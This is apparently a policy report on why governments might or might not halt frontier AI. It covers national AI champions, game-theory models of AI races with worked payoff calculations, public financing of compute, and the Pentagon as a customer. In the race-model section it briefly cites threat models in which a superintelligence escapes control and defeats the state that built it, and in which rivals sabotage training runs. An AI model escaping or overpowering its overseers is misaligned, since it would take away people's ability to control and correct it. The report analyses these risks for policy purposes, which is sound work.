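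Meanwhile, the leaders were widening their lead. The science minister conceded that the contest's evaluation system was "lagging behind global standards", and in October his ministry announced a second, much larger programme instead of ending the first. It plans to invest 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) from 2027, including 3.9 trillion for 10,000 Nvidia chips, and private companies must match the investment. Nam (2026) reports in *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* that the ministry had considered aiming for a mid-tier model but chose to compete with the world's best.

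Lee Seong-yeob, a professor at Korea University, questions whether the original contest still makes sense. He argues in Lee (2026), *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*, that if the new programme succeeds, companies and public agencies will use its model instead. The minister answers that industry also needs cheaper, specialised models, and that the new programme is meant to counter cybersecurity threats. These are reasonable arguments, but they don't explain the target of second place.

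### What the four cases have in common

| Flagship | Does the state pay despite low other returns? | Summit or showcase | National name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | Little evidence, since most of the money is private | AI summit in Paris | No |
| Jais, Falcon and K2 Horizon | Partly, though Falcon's maker has also spun out defence companies | Little evidence for the models themselves | Yes, except K2 Horizon |
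| Humain | Partly, for its own model but not for its data centres | Launch timed to a presidential visit | No |
| South Korea's contest | Probably, for the original programme | Public presentations in Seoul | "National team AI" |

None of the four meets every part of the test. South Korea comes closest, but insurance against a foreign cut-off could justify part of its spending. That insurance requires only a model that works well enough and stays available, while a place in the world rankings matters mainly to a state that wants other countries' admiration. Prestige therefore seems to affect how ambitious governments' AI goals are more than whether they back AI at all.

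### Would a government stop its own champion?

A government that has tied the nation's reputation to one company will find it harder to punish that company. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for general-purpose models in the European Union's AI Act and proposed codes of conduct instead. Mistral had lobbied for lighter rules with help from Cédric O, a former French digital minister who had become its adviser. The Union adopted binding rules anyway, with some exemptions for freely available models. France's attachment to its champion weakened the rules but did not prevent them, and France might have resisted longer if it had been deciding alone.

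Korea's experience suggests that governments also find it awkward to drop a national champion. The vice-minister in charge admitted that the contest had created a "stigma" for the companies it eliminated, and officials feared that ending it would damage the expertise built up over the previous year. A government that hesitates to close a programme that can no longer reach its target would probably hesitate more to close one that was succeeding.

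Some restraints also damage prestige more than others. A security-minded government can tolerate restricted access to a model, since its own agencies keep access. But a secret model brings no prestige, and a two-month delay may let a rival claim to be first. A government seeking prestige would therefore resist even the milder restraints on a record-breaking model.

The same pride can make a government stop after a public disaster. When the space shuttle Challenger broke apart on live television in 1986, NASA grounded the remaining shuttles for more than two and a half years, although they were a symbol of American leadership. If a president had promoted an AI model by name and it then caused a visible accident, the government would face similar embarrassment.

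Shame can restrain a government only if people find out what went wrong. In 1960 a Soviet missile exploded on its launch pad and killed dozens of people, including the commander of the country's missile forces. The Soviet government announced that he had died in a plane crash and hid the truth for decades. Shame can lead a government to cover up a failure as easily as to halt a project, particularly where the press is not free. It also usually comes after the harm. And once a sponsor has published a model for anyone to download, as Abu Dhabi did with K2 Horizon, it can't withdraw the copies.

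None of these four sponsors has a leading model, so none has had to choose between stopping a model and keeping a lead. The United States and China each have several strong developers. Either country could stop one company's model and still have another to boast about, but an order covering every developer would put the country's standing at risk.

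## Formal models: when would a state in the lead stop?

A government that leads in frontier AI and is considering a halt has to guess how dangerous its AI model is and what its rival will do. Game theorists study choices like this, where one side's result depends on what the other side does, and several have modelled AI races since 2013. Their work is useful for working out what a government would have to believe for stopping to be the better choice, but not for forecasting what Washington or Beijing will do.

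### A worked example

Suppose a leading state has finished a model that would beat its rival's and must either deploy it or stop. The leader's payoff is 10 if it deploys successfully, −10 if it stops and falls behind because the rival then deploys successfully, and 0 if both stop. A disaster gives each side a payoff of −100, whoever causes it. Let p be the chance that a deployment by either side causes a disaster, and r the chance that the rival also stops. If the leader deploys, nothing the rival does afterwards changes the payoffs.

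On average, deploying is worth 10(1 − p) − 100p. Stopping is worth 0 if the rival also stops. If the rival goes ahead, the leader faces the same chance of disaster and otherwise falls behind, so stopping is worth −(1 − r)[100p + 10(1 − p)] on average. Write V for the value of winning, L for the cost of falling behind and D for the cost of a disaster. The leader then does better to stop when:

r > 1 − [pD − (1 − p)V] / [pD + (1 − p)L]

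| Chance of disaster (p) | How likely the rival must be to stop (r) |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | No r is high enough |
| 0.1 | 0.95 |
| 0.2 | 0.57 |
| 0.3 | 0.38 |
| 0.5 | 0.18 |

If p is below about 0.09, the leader does better to deploy even if it is certain that the rival would stop. As p rises above that, how sure the leader must be that the rival would stop before it should stop too falls quickly. A leader that thinks its rival is 60% likely to stop should deploy if p is 0.15 and stop if p is 0.25.

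The decision therefore depends heavily on what the leader believes about p, which nobody can measure for a new model. If p is 0.25 but officials believe it is 0.15, they deploy, with an average result of −17.5, when stopping would have brought −13.

Investment could lower a government's estimate of the danger, p, without anybody lying. A minister who announced the project would have to admit an expensive mistake if p turned out to be high. Officials learn much of what they know about a model from the company that sells it and the agencies that use it. Months of trouble-free use are also weak evidence that a rare disaster won't happen. And a government is unlikely to put someone who thinks p is 0.5 in charge of its national AI programme. Even honest errors do harm when several states are racing, because the state that most underestimates the danger is the most likely to deploy.

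Dependence on the model would discourage even officials who estimated p correctly from stopping. If withdrawing the model meant losing work worth 5 to the leader, then at a p of 0.3 the leader would need an r of 0.51 rather than 0.38 to justify stopping. If p were below about 0.14, no r would be high enough.

### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma?

*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* (2026), an online forum essay, argues that racing is not always a state's best choice. People who think a race is inevitable usually have in mind a prisoner's dilemma, where racing is always the best choice. The essay uses almost the same set-up as the example above, but with two evenly matched states. In this set-up, the race is a prisoner's dilemma only while p is below V / (V + D). A state should be open to an agreement once p reaches 10% if it considers a disaster nine times as bad as winning is good,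 or once p reaches 1% if it considers a disaster 99 times as bad.

The harm from losing, L, does not appear in that formula. Fear of losing therefore cannot by itself turn a trust dilemma into a prisoner's dilemma, but it does raise the amount of trust a state needs. If L were 50 instead of 10 in the worked example, the leader would need an r of 0.65 when p is 0.3.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) finds a similar threshold. In its model, two equal countries each choose either a baseline pace or a faster, riskier one. The country that gets AGI first receives A and the other receives B, but if either accelerates, both lose c because of the added danger. A country that keeps to the baseline pace has a chance x, below one half, of beating one that accelerates. The race is a prisoner's dilemma if (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater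 than c. For example, if coming first is worth 10, coming second is worth 2 and keeping to the baseline pace while the other accelerates cuts a country's chance of winning from 50% to 30%, both countries will accelerate unless c is above 1.6.

Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose again in each round until one of them reaches AGI. In this version, cooperation is easier while AGI is unlikely to arrive in the next round, because the steady returns from ordinary AI matter more than the final prize. This suggests that governments should negotiate early. It also gives them a reason to be careful with subsidies, since a subsidy that makes rapid development more profitable makes an agreement harder to keep.

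Even the cautious country in this model keeps building. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, consider states that might not build superintelligence at all. They accept two beliefs held by people who favour racing, that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that governments know this. But a rival would then have reason to attack the project before it was finished. If the system escaped, it could defeat the army of the state that built it. Even if it stayed under control, the few people who controlled it could overpower the rest of their country. Katzke and Futerman conclude that both states would prefer that neither built it, which makes the race a trust dilemma.

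How much trust a state needs is less clear. Katzke and Futerman argue that inspections could be far from perfect and still suffice, and they illustrate the dilemma with payoffs of 10 for each state if both hold back and 1 if both race. They mistakenly swap the payoffs for racing alone and holding back alone, which makes holding back better whatever the rival does and contradicts their text. With the payoffs corrected, a state should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than 11% likely to do the same.

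Elsewhere, however, they imagine an American government that sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence and a 20% chance that China will build one if America doesn't. It considers Chinese superintelligence as bad as human extinction, so it builds. It would stop only if it were more than 90% sure that China would not build. Weak inspections might make it 11% sure but not 90%, so the case for an agreement depends on how bad leaders think defeat would be.

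### More competitors and better information

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), the oldest of these models, gives teams no option to stop. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and each chooses only how careful to be. Each team is given a random capability between 0 and some maximum. It then picks a safety level between 0 and 1, and its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score wins, and the chance of disaster is 1 minus the winner's safety level. Another parameter, enmity, measures how much a team minds losing. At an enmity of 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

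With an enmity of 1 and a maximum capability of 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Three teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 33% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 50% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 53% |

Extra competitors raise the danger because each team has to give up more safety to win. Information about capabilities also raises it, because a team that knows it is barely ahead will cut its precautions to stay there. When every team's capability is public and enmity is 1, the leader's safety level equals its lead, so a lead of 0.3 means a 70% chance of disaster.

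Both results have exceptions. Public information can be safer than private information when enmity is low and capability matters little. Adding teams can reduce the danger when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability, because only weak teams gamble in that case, and a weak team rarely wins against many others.

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the team with the highest score always wins. In *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (2023), Emery-Xu, Park and Trager add luck. They call a race decisive if a small advantage makes victory very likely. Under their formula, a lead of 0.1 gives a 52% chance of winning when decisiveness is 1 and a 99% chance when it is 50. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because giving up a little safety then greatly improves the chance of victory.

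Luck also changes the effect of information. States take more care when they learn they are far apart and cut corners when they learn they are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the first effect is stronger unless the race is highly decisive, with little left to luck, so knowing a rival's capability usually makes a race safer than knowing only one's own. They cite Albert Einstein, who said after the war that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb if he had known Germany would fail to build one.

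It is hard to say how decisive the AI race is. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect a race to be highly decisive when the new technology is an iteration of an existing one, and developers often build new AI models by improving old ones. But no country has yet turned a lead of a few months into a lasting victory. That could change if AI takes over AI research, because a small lead could then grow by itself.

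### When the laggard keeps going

A leader that stops has to consider what a state just behind it will do. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a draft marked as preliminary, models states that can each wait to deploy a technology until they understand it better. A laggard that is far behind, or not very hostile, tends to wait. A hostile laggard that is fairly close may deploy something dangerous, because cutting corners is its only chance of winning. In that case, the risk of disaster falls if the laggard catches up. American export controls may therefore discourage China from taking that risk if they keep it well behind, but may encourage it to do so if they keep it only slightly behind.

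Stafford and colleagues also find that safety research can increase the total risk, because a state that would have waited may deploy a technology if it becomes somewhat safer. Further improvements reduce the risk once the technology is safe enough.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model a moratorium on superintelligence directly. Each of two states either races, accepting a 15% risk of disaster if it wins, or pauses to make its work completely safe. A state that pauses can still win, but more slowly. If a safe victory is worth 1 and losing is worth 0, their formulas give the following results for evenly matched states with little uncertainty about the technology:

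- Both states race if a disaster costs less than about 1.6.
- Between 1.6 and 8.9, they face a trust dilemma.
- Above 8.9, each does better to pause whatever the other does.

Doubling the uncertainty lowers these thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2, since racing is less attractive when it may not bring victory.

A state with a clear lead may do better to stop alone. Suppose it would win 88% of the time if both states raced or both stopped. Stopping while the laggard races cuts the leader's chance to 62%, but it is still better off stopping once the harm from a disaster exceeds about 1.4. The laggard can raise its chance from 12% to 38% by racing after the leader has stopped, so it keeps racing until the harm reaches about 3.6. Between 1.4 and 3.6, only the leader stops.

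This is the clearest theoretical case for a leading state to halt, but it assumes that a pause removes all danger. If a pause only halved the risk, the leader would give up part of its lead for a much smaller reduction in risk. Two of the seven authors also have ties to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

### Bargains, sabotage and reassurance

In *The IAEA Solution*, another preliminary draft, Stafford and Trager (2022) explain why paying a laggard to stay out of the race would often fail. The laggard could take a single payment and keep racing. If the leader promised yearly payments, it would stop paying once it was too far ahead to catch, and the laggard would foresee this. Sharing technology works better because it keeps the laggard close enough to start racing again if the leader breaks its word.

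When the prize is large, such a bargain is possible only if the gap between leader and laggard is neither too small nor too large. A laggard that is almost level may prefer to try to win, while a leader has no reason to bargain with one that is far behind. Stafford and Trager compare the arrangement to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons promised not to build them and received help with civilian nuclear power. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons, but only nine have. In this bargain, though, the laggard gives something up while the leader continues its work under less pressure. The recent American chip sales to China were not such a deal, because the United States asked for a share of the revenue rather than restraint.

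In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) rely instead on the threat of sabotage. They reject a voluntary moratorium because armed forces want the capabilities it would forbid and because neither side could check on the other. They expect rivals to sabotage any state that tries to dominate the others through AI, by means ranging from cyberattacks that quietly spoil a training run to strikes on data centres. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and argue that the leading AI powers are already in this position.

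Suppose each side in the worked example also has a 50% chance of sabotaging the other's project before it does any good or harm, and loses 5 if its own project is wrecked. When p is 0.3, the leader now needs an r of only 0.24 to stop, instead of 0.38, and it might stop at a p as low as 0.045. The possibility of sabotage makes deployment less rewarding, and it makes stopping safer because a state that has stopped can still sabotage a rival that hasn't.

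This calculation leaves out the chance that sabotage starts a war. Katzke and Futerman think a state might attack because it expects the fighting to stay limited, and it could be wrong. Sabotage is also more useful against a training run than against a finished model, since the targeted state can keep copies of the model in many places.

The reassurance that Patell and Guest propose for avoiding an attack could also make a rival more willing to stop. A government that expected defeat to destroy its state might set L at 100. When p is 0.3, it would stop only if it thought the United States was at least 77% likely to do the same. If the United States could persuade it that defeat would mean a loss of only 10, this threshold would fall to 38%.

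Promises alone would do little to reassure other states. A penalty that seems large today might look trivial to a country that AI had made far richer and stronger, and a later president might have different aims. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary. Patell and Guest therefore also consider "foreclosure guarantees", steps that would make it difficult or impossible for the United States to threaten another state's survival. More modest measures include writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules that developers train their models to follow.

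None of this would fully reassure a rival that was certain the United States would gain overwhelming power and would want to use it. A rival that doubted either point would be easier to reassure. Talks between the United States and China could help in a simpler way, by giving each side reason to raise its estimate of r.

### Divided governments and guessed numbers

In all these models, a state is a single decision-maker. Roussel and colleagues concede that an American president also has to win elections, which can make a quick success worth more than long-term safety. A president might enjoy the credit for a launch and leave office before anything went wrong. Divided power can also favour restraint, since a court or regulator might block an AI model that the president wanted to deploy.

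Most of the models also assume that both sides see the same danger. Suppose the leader thinks p is 0.3 but knows its rival thinks p is 0.05. In the worked example, the rival will deploy whatever happens, so r is 0. The leader expects to lose 23 by deploying and 37 by stopping, so it deploys a model it believes is very dangerous. The leader would have to convince its rival of the danger too before stopping became attractive.

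The numbers are guesses. Roussel and colleagues chose their 15% after looking at surveys of AI researchers. In one survey, between 38% and 51% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome. These answers are about advanced AI in general, but a government would need a figure for one particular model.

Estimates of how bad a disaster would be vary even more. Hendrycks and colleagues recount that before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton would accept no more than a three-in-a-million chance of igniting the atmosphere. In the worked example, a state would set that limit if it considered a disaster about 330,000 times as bad as winning was good. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials in an AI race might accept a risk above 10%, which implies a ratio of less than nine.

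Treating deployment as a one-time decision can also hide the danger. Suppose a leader must release twenty models in a row to keep one lead worth 10, and each release carries a 2% risk of disaster. Each release passes the test if officials consider it separately, but the chance of at least one disaster is 33%. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) adds such cumulative risks to a series of race games and finds that they could create conditions for cooperation. A government would have to add up the risks before it could act on them, but the officials who approve each release may have no reason to do so.

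## Public money, land and energy for AI compute

Private companies pay for most of the compute behind frontier AI. Governments help by lending money, buying shares, cutting taxes and finding land and electricity. Each kind of help gives the state a different interest in the industry's growth. A government that has lent billions to a data-centre company would lose far more if the computers stood idle than one that has only approved the building.

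### Loans and guarantees

A government can lend to a company more cheaply than a bank would, or guarantee a bank's loan, which costs little unless the borrower fails to repay. The American Department of Energy does both, and much of its recent lending pays for electricity that data centres need. In November 2025 it lent $1 billion to Constellation Energy to restart a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Microsoft has agreed to buy the reactor's power for twenty years. In February 2026 the department signed $26.5 billion in loans to Southern Company, a group of utilities in the south-east. Compute Law Blog calls this the largest loan package in the department's history. Borrowers usually draw the money in stages as they build.

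The Defense Department may lend to the AI industry too. Its Office of Strategic Capital finances companies that make materials and technology for the armed forces, and the Trump administration raised the office's lending authority from about $1 billion to $200 billion, according to ProPublica. In September 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that the office was discussing a loan of about $5 billion to Fluidstack, which runs AI data centres and works with Google and Anthropic. The money would go to American suppliers and component makers rather than to a new data centre, according to 凤凰网's *AI烧钱烧到五角大楼坐不住，50亿美元加码基础设施* (2026). The loan would be the office's largest so far and more than a quarter of Fluidstack's $18 billion valuation. No report of a signed loan had appeared by early December.

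### Shares in chipmakers and AI developers

The American government rarely owned shares in healthy companies before 2025, and CSIS's *Understanding Federal Equity Investments in Strategic Companies* describes the change as a significant shift in industrial policy. In August 2025 the government agreed to take 9.9% of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, paid with grants it had already awarded to Intel but not yet handed over. The stake was worth about $36 billion by April 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Government Stake in Intel Has Jumped 300% to $36 Billion* (2026), and $42 billion by July, according to Fortune (2026).

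The Next Web's *US government’s Intel stake jumps 300% to $36B* points out that nobody in Washington has explained what the government plans to do with its Intel shares. After the government rescued General Motors in the financial crisis, it sold all its GM shares by 2013, at a loss of about $12.1 billion. The Intel stake did not come from a crisis rescue, so there is no obvious time to sell it.

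CFR's *Washington’s Growing Portfolio* counts thirty deals involving direct government ownership since January 2025, with announced investments of $26.7 billion. Many of the companies mine minerals or produce energy rather than build AI. In August, Fortune (2026) described small investors rushing to guess which company the government would back next. Those investors are also voters, and they would lose money alongside the government if its actions made the shares fall.

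In June 2026 President Trump confirmed that officials were discussing government stakes in AI developers. Under one plan, OpenAI would donate shares to a fund that paid some of its profits to American households (Deutscher, 2026, *US government could take stakes in major AI companies*). The left-wing senator Bernie Sanders had just proposed that the government take a half share of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and Trump said his and Sanders's economic ideas "aren't that far apart". By July the talks concerned a 5% stake in OpenAI, worth $42.6 billion at the company's latest valuation. The talks were at an early stage, and the plan might need an act of Congress (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government*). No agreement had become public by early December.

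A household dividend would give voters a reason to oppose a halt, but perhaps not a strong one. If a 5% stake in OpenAI earned 5% a year, each of America's roughly 130 million households would get about $16 a year. At the same rate of return, 50% stakes in both OpenAI and Anthropic would pay each household about $350 a year, enough for people to notice.

### Tax relief

Many American states exempt data-centre equipment from sales tax. Virginia, which has more data centres than any other state, gave up $928 million this way in the 2023 financial year. The federal government lets companies defer tax. Under a law of July 2025, they can deduct the full cost of equipment from their profits in the year they buy it, instead of spreading the deduction over several years. With a corporate tax rate of 21%, a profitable company that buys $1 billion of chips can cut that year's tax bill by $210 million.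 It will pay more in later years because it has already used the deduction, so the government is in effect making an interest-free loan.

### Land, permits and electricity

In January 2025, during his last week in office, President Biden ordered the Departments of Defense and Energy to lease federal land for AI data centres. Developers would have had to match their electricity use with clean power and assess the national security risks of models they trained on the sites.

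President Trump revoked that order in July 2025 and issued his own, which covers data centres that cost at least $500 million or need more than 100 megawatts of new electricity. It told agencies to exempt more of these projects from detailed environmental review, and to presume that federal aid covering less than half of a project's cost does not trigger such a review. It also asked the Commerce Department to offer loans, grants and tax incentives, but provided no money for them. State and local authorities issue many of the permits that a data centre on private land needs, which limits what a federal order can speed up.

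The following day the Department of Energy named four sites for AI data centres and power plants: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. All are old nuclear research or production sites. The Department of Energy's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) promotes these plans as a way to "win the global AI race", but it also describes the department's work testing models for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons risks. The government could therefore make such tests a condition of a lease, much as Biden's order would have done.

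In February 2026 the American and Japanese governments announced about $33 billion for gas power plants at a fifth site, near an old federal uranium plant in southern Ohio. The money is part of Japan's promise to invest in the United States in return for lower tariffs. On 5 December SB Energy, the company that plans to build the gas plants, still had no signed government funding agreement, according to *What Closed, and What Is Still Waiting* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026).

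A data centre with a building permit may still wait years for a grid connection. In October 2025 the US Department of Energy guaranteed $1.6 billion of borrowing by American Electric Power, a large utility, to rebuild about 5,000 miles of transmission lines. The department expects data centres to use up to 9% of American electricity by 2030. In November 2025 the British government announced electricity discounts of up to £24 per megawatt-hour for data centres in certain "AI growth zones" from 2027. At the maximum discount, a 100-megawatt centre running at full load all year would save about £21 million.

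### Public supercomputers and the Genesis Mission

Governments also buy compute for researchers who can't afford it. The Ada Lovelace Institute calls this "public compute", which can be a voucher for a private cloud service or time on a state-run supercomputer. Britain opened the £225 million Isambard-AI, which has about 5,400 Nvidia chips, in July 2025. Germany and the European Union opened JUPITER, a €500 million machine with about 24,000 Nvidia chips, that September. By comparison, Elon Musk's company xAI planned 550,000 newer chips for a single site in Memphis, according to a list of AI clusters from the research group Epoch AI.

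In the United States, the largest public programme of this kind is the Genesis Mission. President Trump launched it in November 2025 to combine the Department of Energy's supercomputers and scientific data into one AI platform for research. More than a dozen agencies have since joined. The department offered $293 million to research teams and required larger teams to include a company. Companies outnumbered universities, national laboratories and non-profits in the first 278 awards.

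Companies have promised the programme more than that. On 8 October 2026 the White House announced that 11 of them had committed $2.4 billion in AI tools and compute credits (Wilkinson, 2026, *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*). Nvidia promised $1 billion, AMD $500 million and OpenAI $200 million. Providing a credit may cost a company much less than its list price. Free access can also make scientists dependent on a company's tools, which they will have to pay for when the credits run out.

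### The Gulf, the European Union and Britain

Gulf governments can offer land, energy and capital together, but they need American permission to import the best chips. In May 2025 the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, covering 10 square miles. The Emirati company G42 is to build it, and American companies are to help run it. In return, the Emirates promised to finance data centres in the United States that were at least as large and powerful.

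The chips have come more slowly. In November 2025 the American government allowed G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's advanced chips each, on condition that they met security and reporting rules. 35,000 chips need about 100 megawatts, based on the ratio of chips to power that Epoch AI lists for xAI's Memphis site. The Abu Dhabi campus is designed for about fifty times that. Each expansion gives Washington another opportunity to impose conditions.

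European governments have less money for compute and divide it among more sites. In February 2025 the European Commission announced a plan to raise €200 billion for AI, including €20 billion for a few very large computing centres called gigafactories. It expected private companies to provide €150 billion of the total. Individual public projects are much smaller. Spain, for example, has budgeted $97 million for a health-focused centre with its own supercomputer.

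France has turned to the Gulf for capital. In February 2025 it agreed with the United Arab Emirates on a 1-gigawatt AI campus that would cost €30 billion to €50 billion. The French government can offer the campus a site and plenty of nuclear power without paying for most of the computers.

Britain also relies mainly on private investment. It offers cheaper power and help with planning permission, and ministers have overruled local councils that refused data centres at Iver in Buckinghamshire and Abbots Langley in Hertfordshire.

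### Money announced and money spent

CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI* tracks 185 government-backed AI projects. The United Arab Emirates and Japan account for nearly two-thirds of the disclosed government money, and outside the ten biggest spenders, a country's total rarely exceeds a few hundred million dollars. These sums mix early promises, signed contracts and money already spent, because the original documents often don't distinguish them.

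Headline sums can be misleading. For example, CNAS lists an Abu Dhabi government cloud with more than 4,000 advanced Nvidia chips at $3.54 billion. Even at $50,000 each, 4,000 chips would cost only $200 million. The $3.54 billion matches the budget for the emirate's entire 2025–2027 digital government programme, so most of it probably has little to do with these chips.

Governments also withdraw promises. In August 2024 Britain's new Labour government shelved £1.3 billion of computing projects, including an £800 million supercomputer in Edinburgh, saying its predecessor had not set aside the money. Ten months later it promised up to £750 million for an Edinburgh supercomputer.

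Public contracts and grants are small beside private investment. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts $20.4 billion of American public spending on AI from 2013 to 2024, against $285.9 billion of private investment in 2025 alone. European governments committed about $3.7 billion over the same twelve years, including $1.6 billion in Britain. These public figures cover all kinds of AI, but they understate the state's role because they leave out loans, equity stakes and tax relief. Still, the American government's equity deals, many of them outside AI, total $26.7 billion, only 4% of what America's biggest technology companies expected to spend on computing clusters in 2026.

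Governments' share of AI computing capacity has also shrunk. Epoch AI estimates that private companies owned 40% of the world's capacity in 2019 and 80% in 2025, which leaves at most 20% for governments, universities and joint public-private projects. Private capacity grew 2.7 times a year and public capacity 1.8 times. If both rates continued, the public share would fall to about 14% in 2026. In a separate count of chips, Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of AI compute at the end of 2025.

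### Did the state's help change what companies built?

In the United States, financial aid probably changed little. Most of the cost of a data centre is computing equipment, which sells for similar prices everywhere, and Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy find that a subsidy has to be very large to affect a company's decision. They put typical state tax breaks at about 3% of a centre's value, which may determine whether a company builds in Virginia or Ohio, but not whether it builds at all. The government's loan for restarting Three Mile Island made an existing plan cheaper, since Constellation and Microsoft had announced the restart in September 2024, fourteen months earlier.

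Permits and grid connections matter more. Phillips-Robins and colleagues rank the United States and the Emirates as the most competitive countries for data centres, largely because big projects start running soonest there. Germany comes last because it is slowest. A one-year delay would drop the United States to fifth, behind the Emirates, Finland, Canada and India. Trump's permitting order may help to preserve the American lead but did not create it, since the United States already had nearly three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters in May 2025, two months before the order.

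The state made more difference in the Gulf. Probably nobody would build a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi without a government that controlled land, energy and capital, and an agreement with Washington about chips. Public supercomputers such as JUPITER also exist only because governments paid for them, though they mainly serve researchers rather than frontier AI companies.

### What a sponsor would lose in a halt

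The cost of a halt to the state depends on the kind of help it has given and on how many models it stops.

| Help | Loss if one model stops | Loss if all frontier training stops |
|---|---|---|
| Loan to a utility | Almost nothing | Probably small, though customers may pay for power plants they don't need |
| Loan to a data-centre company | Small, unless the model's developer is the main tenant | Possibly most of the loan |
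| Shares in a chipmaker | Little | Much of the stake's value |
| Shares in one developer | Possibly a large part of the stake | Possibly most of the stake |
| Tax relief | Almost nothing | Taxes the state hoped to collect later |
| Land and permits | Almost nothing | Rent and jobs at unfinished sites |
| Public supercomputer | Nothing | Little, since scientists can use it for other work |

A government would face the most direct conflict of interest if it owned part of a developer. If the American government held 5% of OpenAI and halved the company's value by ordering it to withdraw its best model, the government would lose about $21 billion, or 0.3% of what it spends in a year. If it also held 5% of OpenAI's competitors, it would recover some of that as customers switched to them. Such a loss is too small to outweigh a serious threat to national security, but it might matter to a president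 who had boasted about the investment, especially if the evidence of danger was uncertain.

A halt to all frontier training would cost far more, and most of the cost would fall outside the government's budget. Investment in AI data centres, chips and networks reached 1.4% of American GDP in the first quarter of 2026, twice its earlier share, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. If companies stopped building, construction workers would lose their jobs, share prices would fall and tax receipts would shrink. A government that had spent nothing on AI would face most of these losses too, so the size of the industry discourages a general halt more than the subsidies do.

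### Sponsors also have leverage

A government can more easily pressure a company that needs its money or permission. President Trump called for the removal of Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, shortly before the company agreed to give the government shares in return for grants it had expected to receive without giving up any ownership. When the government approved the sale of U.S. Steel to a Japanese company in 2025, it obtained a "golden share" that lets it veto certain decisions, including plant closures. A similar share in an AI developer could let officials block the release of a model, though the purpose of the U.S. Steel veto is to keep production going.

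Lenders can also change their minds. After a 2025 law reorganised the Department of Energy's loan office, the office said it was restructuring, revising or eliminating 80% of the portfolio it had inherited, according to Compute Law Blog. It withdrew $29.9 billion in loans and conditional commitments. Many of these projects reflected the Biden administration's climate policy, so the officials who cancelled them did not have to admit their own mistake. A sponsor may therefore be most willing to end its support just after an election.

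In these cases the American government used its leverage to obtain ownership, protect jobs or change energy policy. Biden's order on federal land would have linked public help to the risks of particular models, but Trump revoked it before any developer had built on those terms.

### Towns and grid operators that refused

Local governments have been more willing to refuse data centres. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, voted unanimously against annexing the site of Project Blue, a $3.6 billion data centre, after residents objected to its use of water and electricity. Pima County had already agreed to sell the developer the land. The developer redesigned the cooling system to use less water and continued the project outside the city limits. In December the state's utility regulators approved the project's electricity supply.

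That month the council of Chandler, another Arizona city, unanimously rejected a data centre. Kyrsten Sinema, a former senator lobbying for the project, had warned that the federal government would soon override local decisions. In Virginia, a judge cancelled the rezoning of about 2,000 acres for data centres because the county had not given residents proper notice. In November 2025 Georgia voters replaced two members of the commission that regulates Southern Company's largest utility, after a campaign dominated by rising electricity bills.

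Ireland restricted new data centres even though large American technology companies provide much of its corporate tax revenue. From about 2022 its grid operator stopped offering connections to new data centres around Dublin, where it feared electricity shortages. By 2024 data centres were using 22% of the country's electricity. In December 2025 the regulator decided to allow new connections, provided that large data centres supply enough of their own generation or storage to meet their demand.

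Ireland's risk of a power shortage was easier to judge than the risk from a misaligned model, because engineers could measure how close the grid was to running short. Local refusals of data centers in America have likewise been about water, noise and bills, which residents can observe directly. These refusals don't affect existing models, and a developer can often build in the next county, but they can still slow the growth of compute because delays cost developers so much.

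## Defence and intelligence agencies as customers

When a government takes a model off the market, its own staff usually lose access too. The loss might slow a tax office's replies to letters, but it might force an army at war to call off operations. Defence and intelligence agencies are therefore the public bodies most likely to oppose a halt, and presidents tend to listen to them. Estimates of what such an agency would lose are normally guesswork, but the American Defense Department's experience in 2026 gives a rough measure. The department removed the only frontier model its classified work relied on during a war.

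### What the Pentagon buys

In July 2025, the Defense Department awarded contracts to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI to develop agents for intelligence, combat and office work. Each was worth up to $200 million, as Albon reported in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (2025). That ceiling is a poor guide to actual spending. The department initially committed just under $2 million to OpenAI, or 1% of the maximum, according to its award notice, and later public accounts of the four contracts give ceilings rather than payments.

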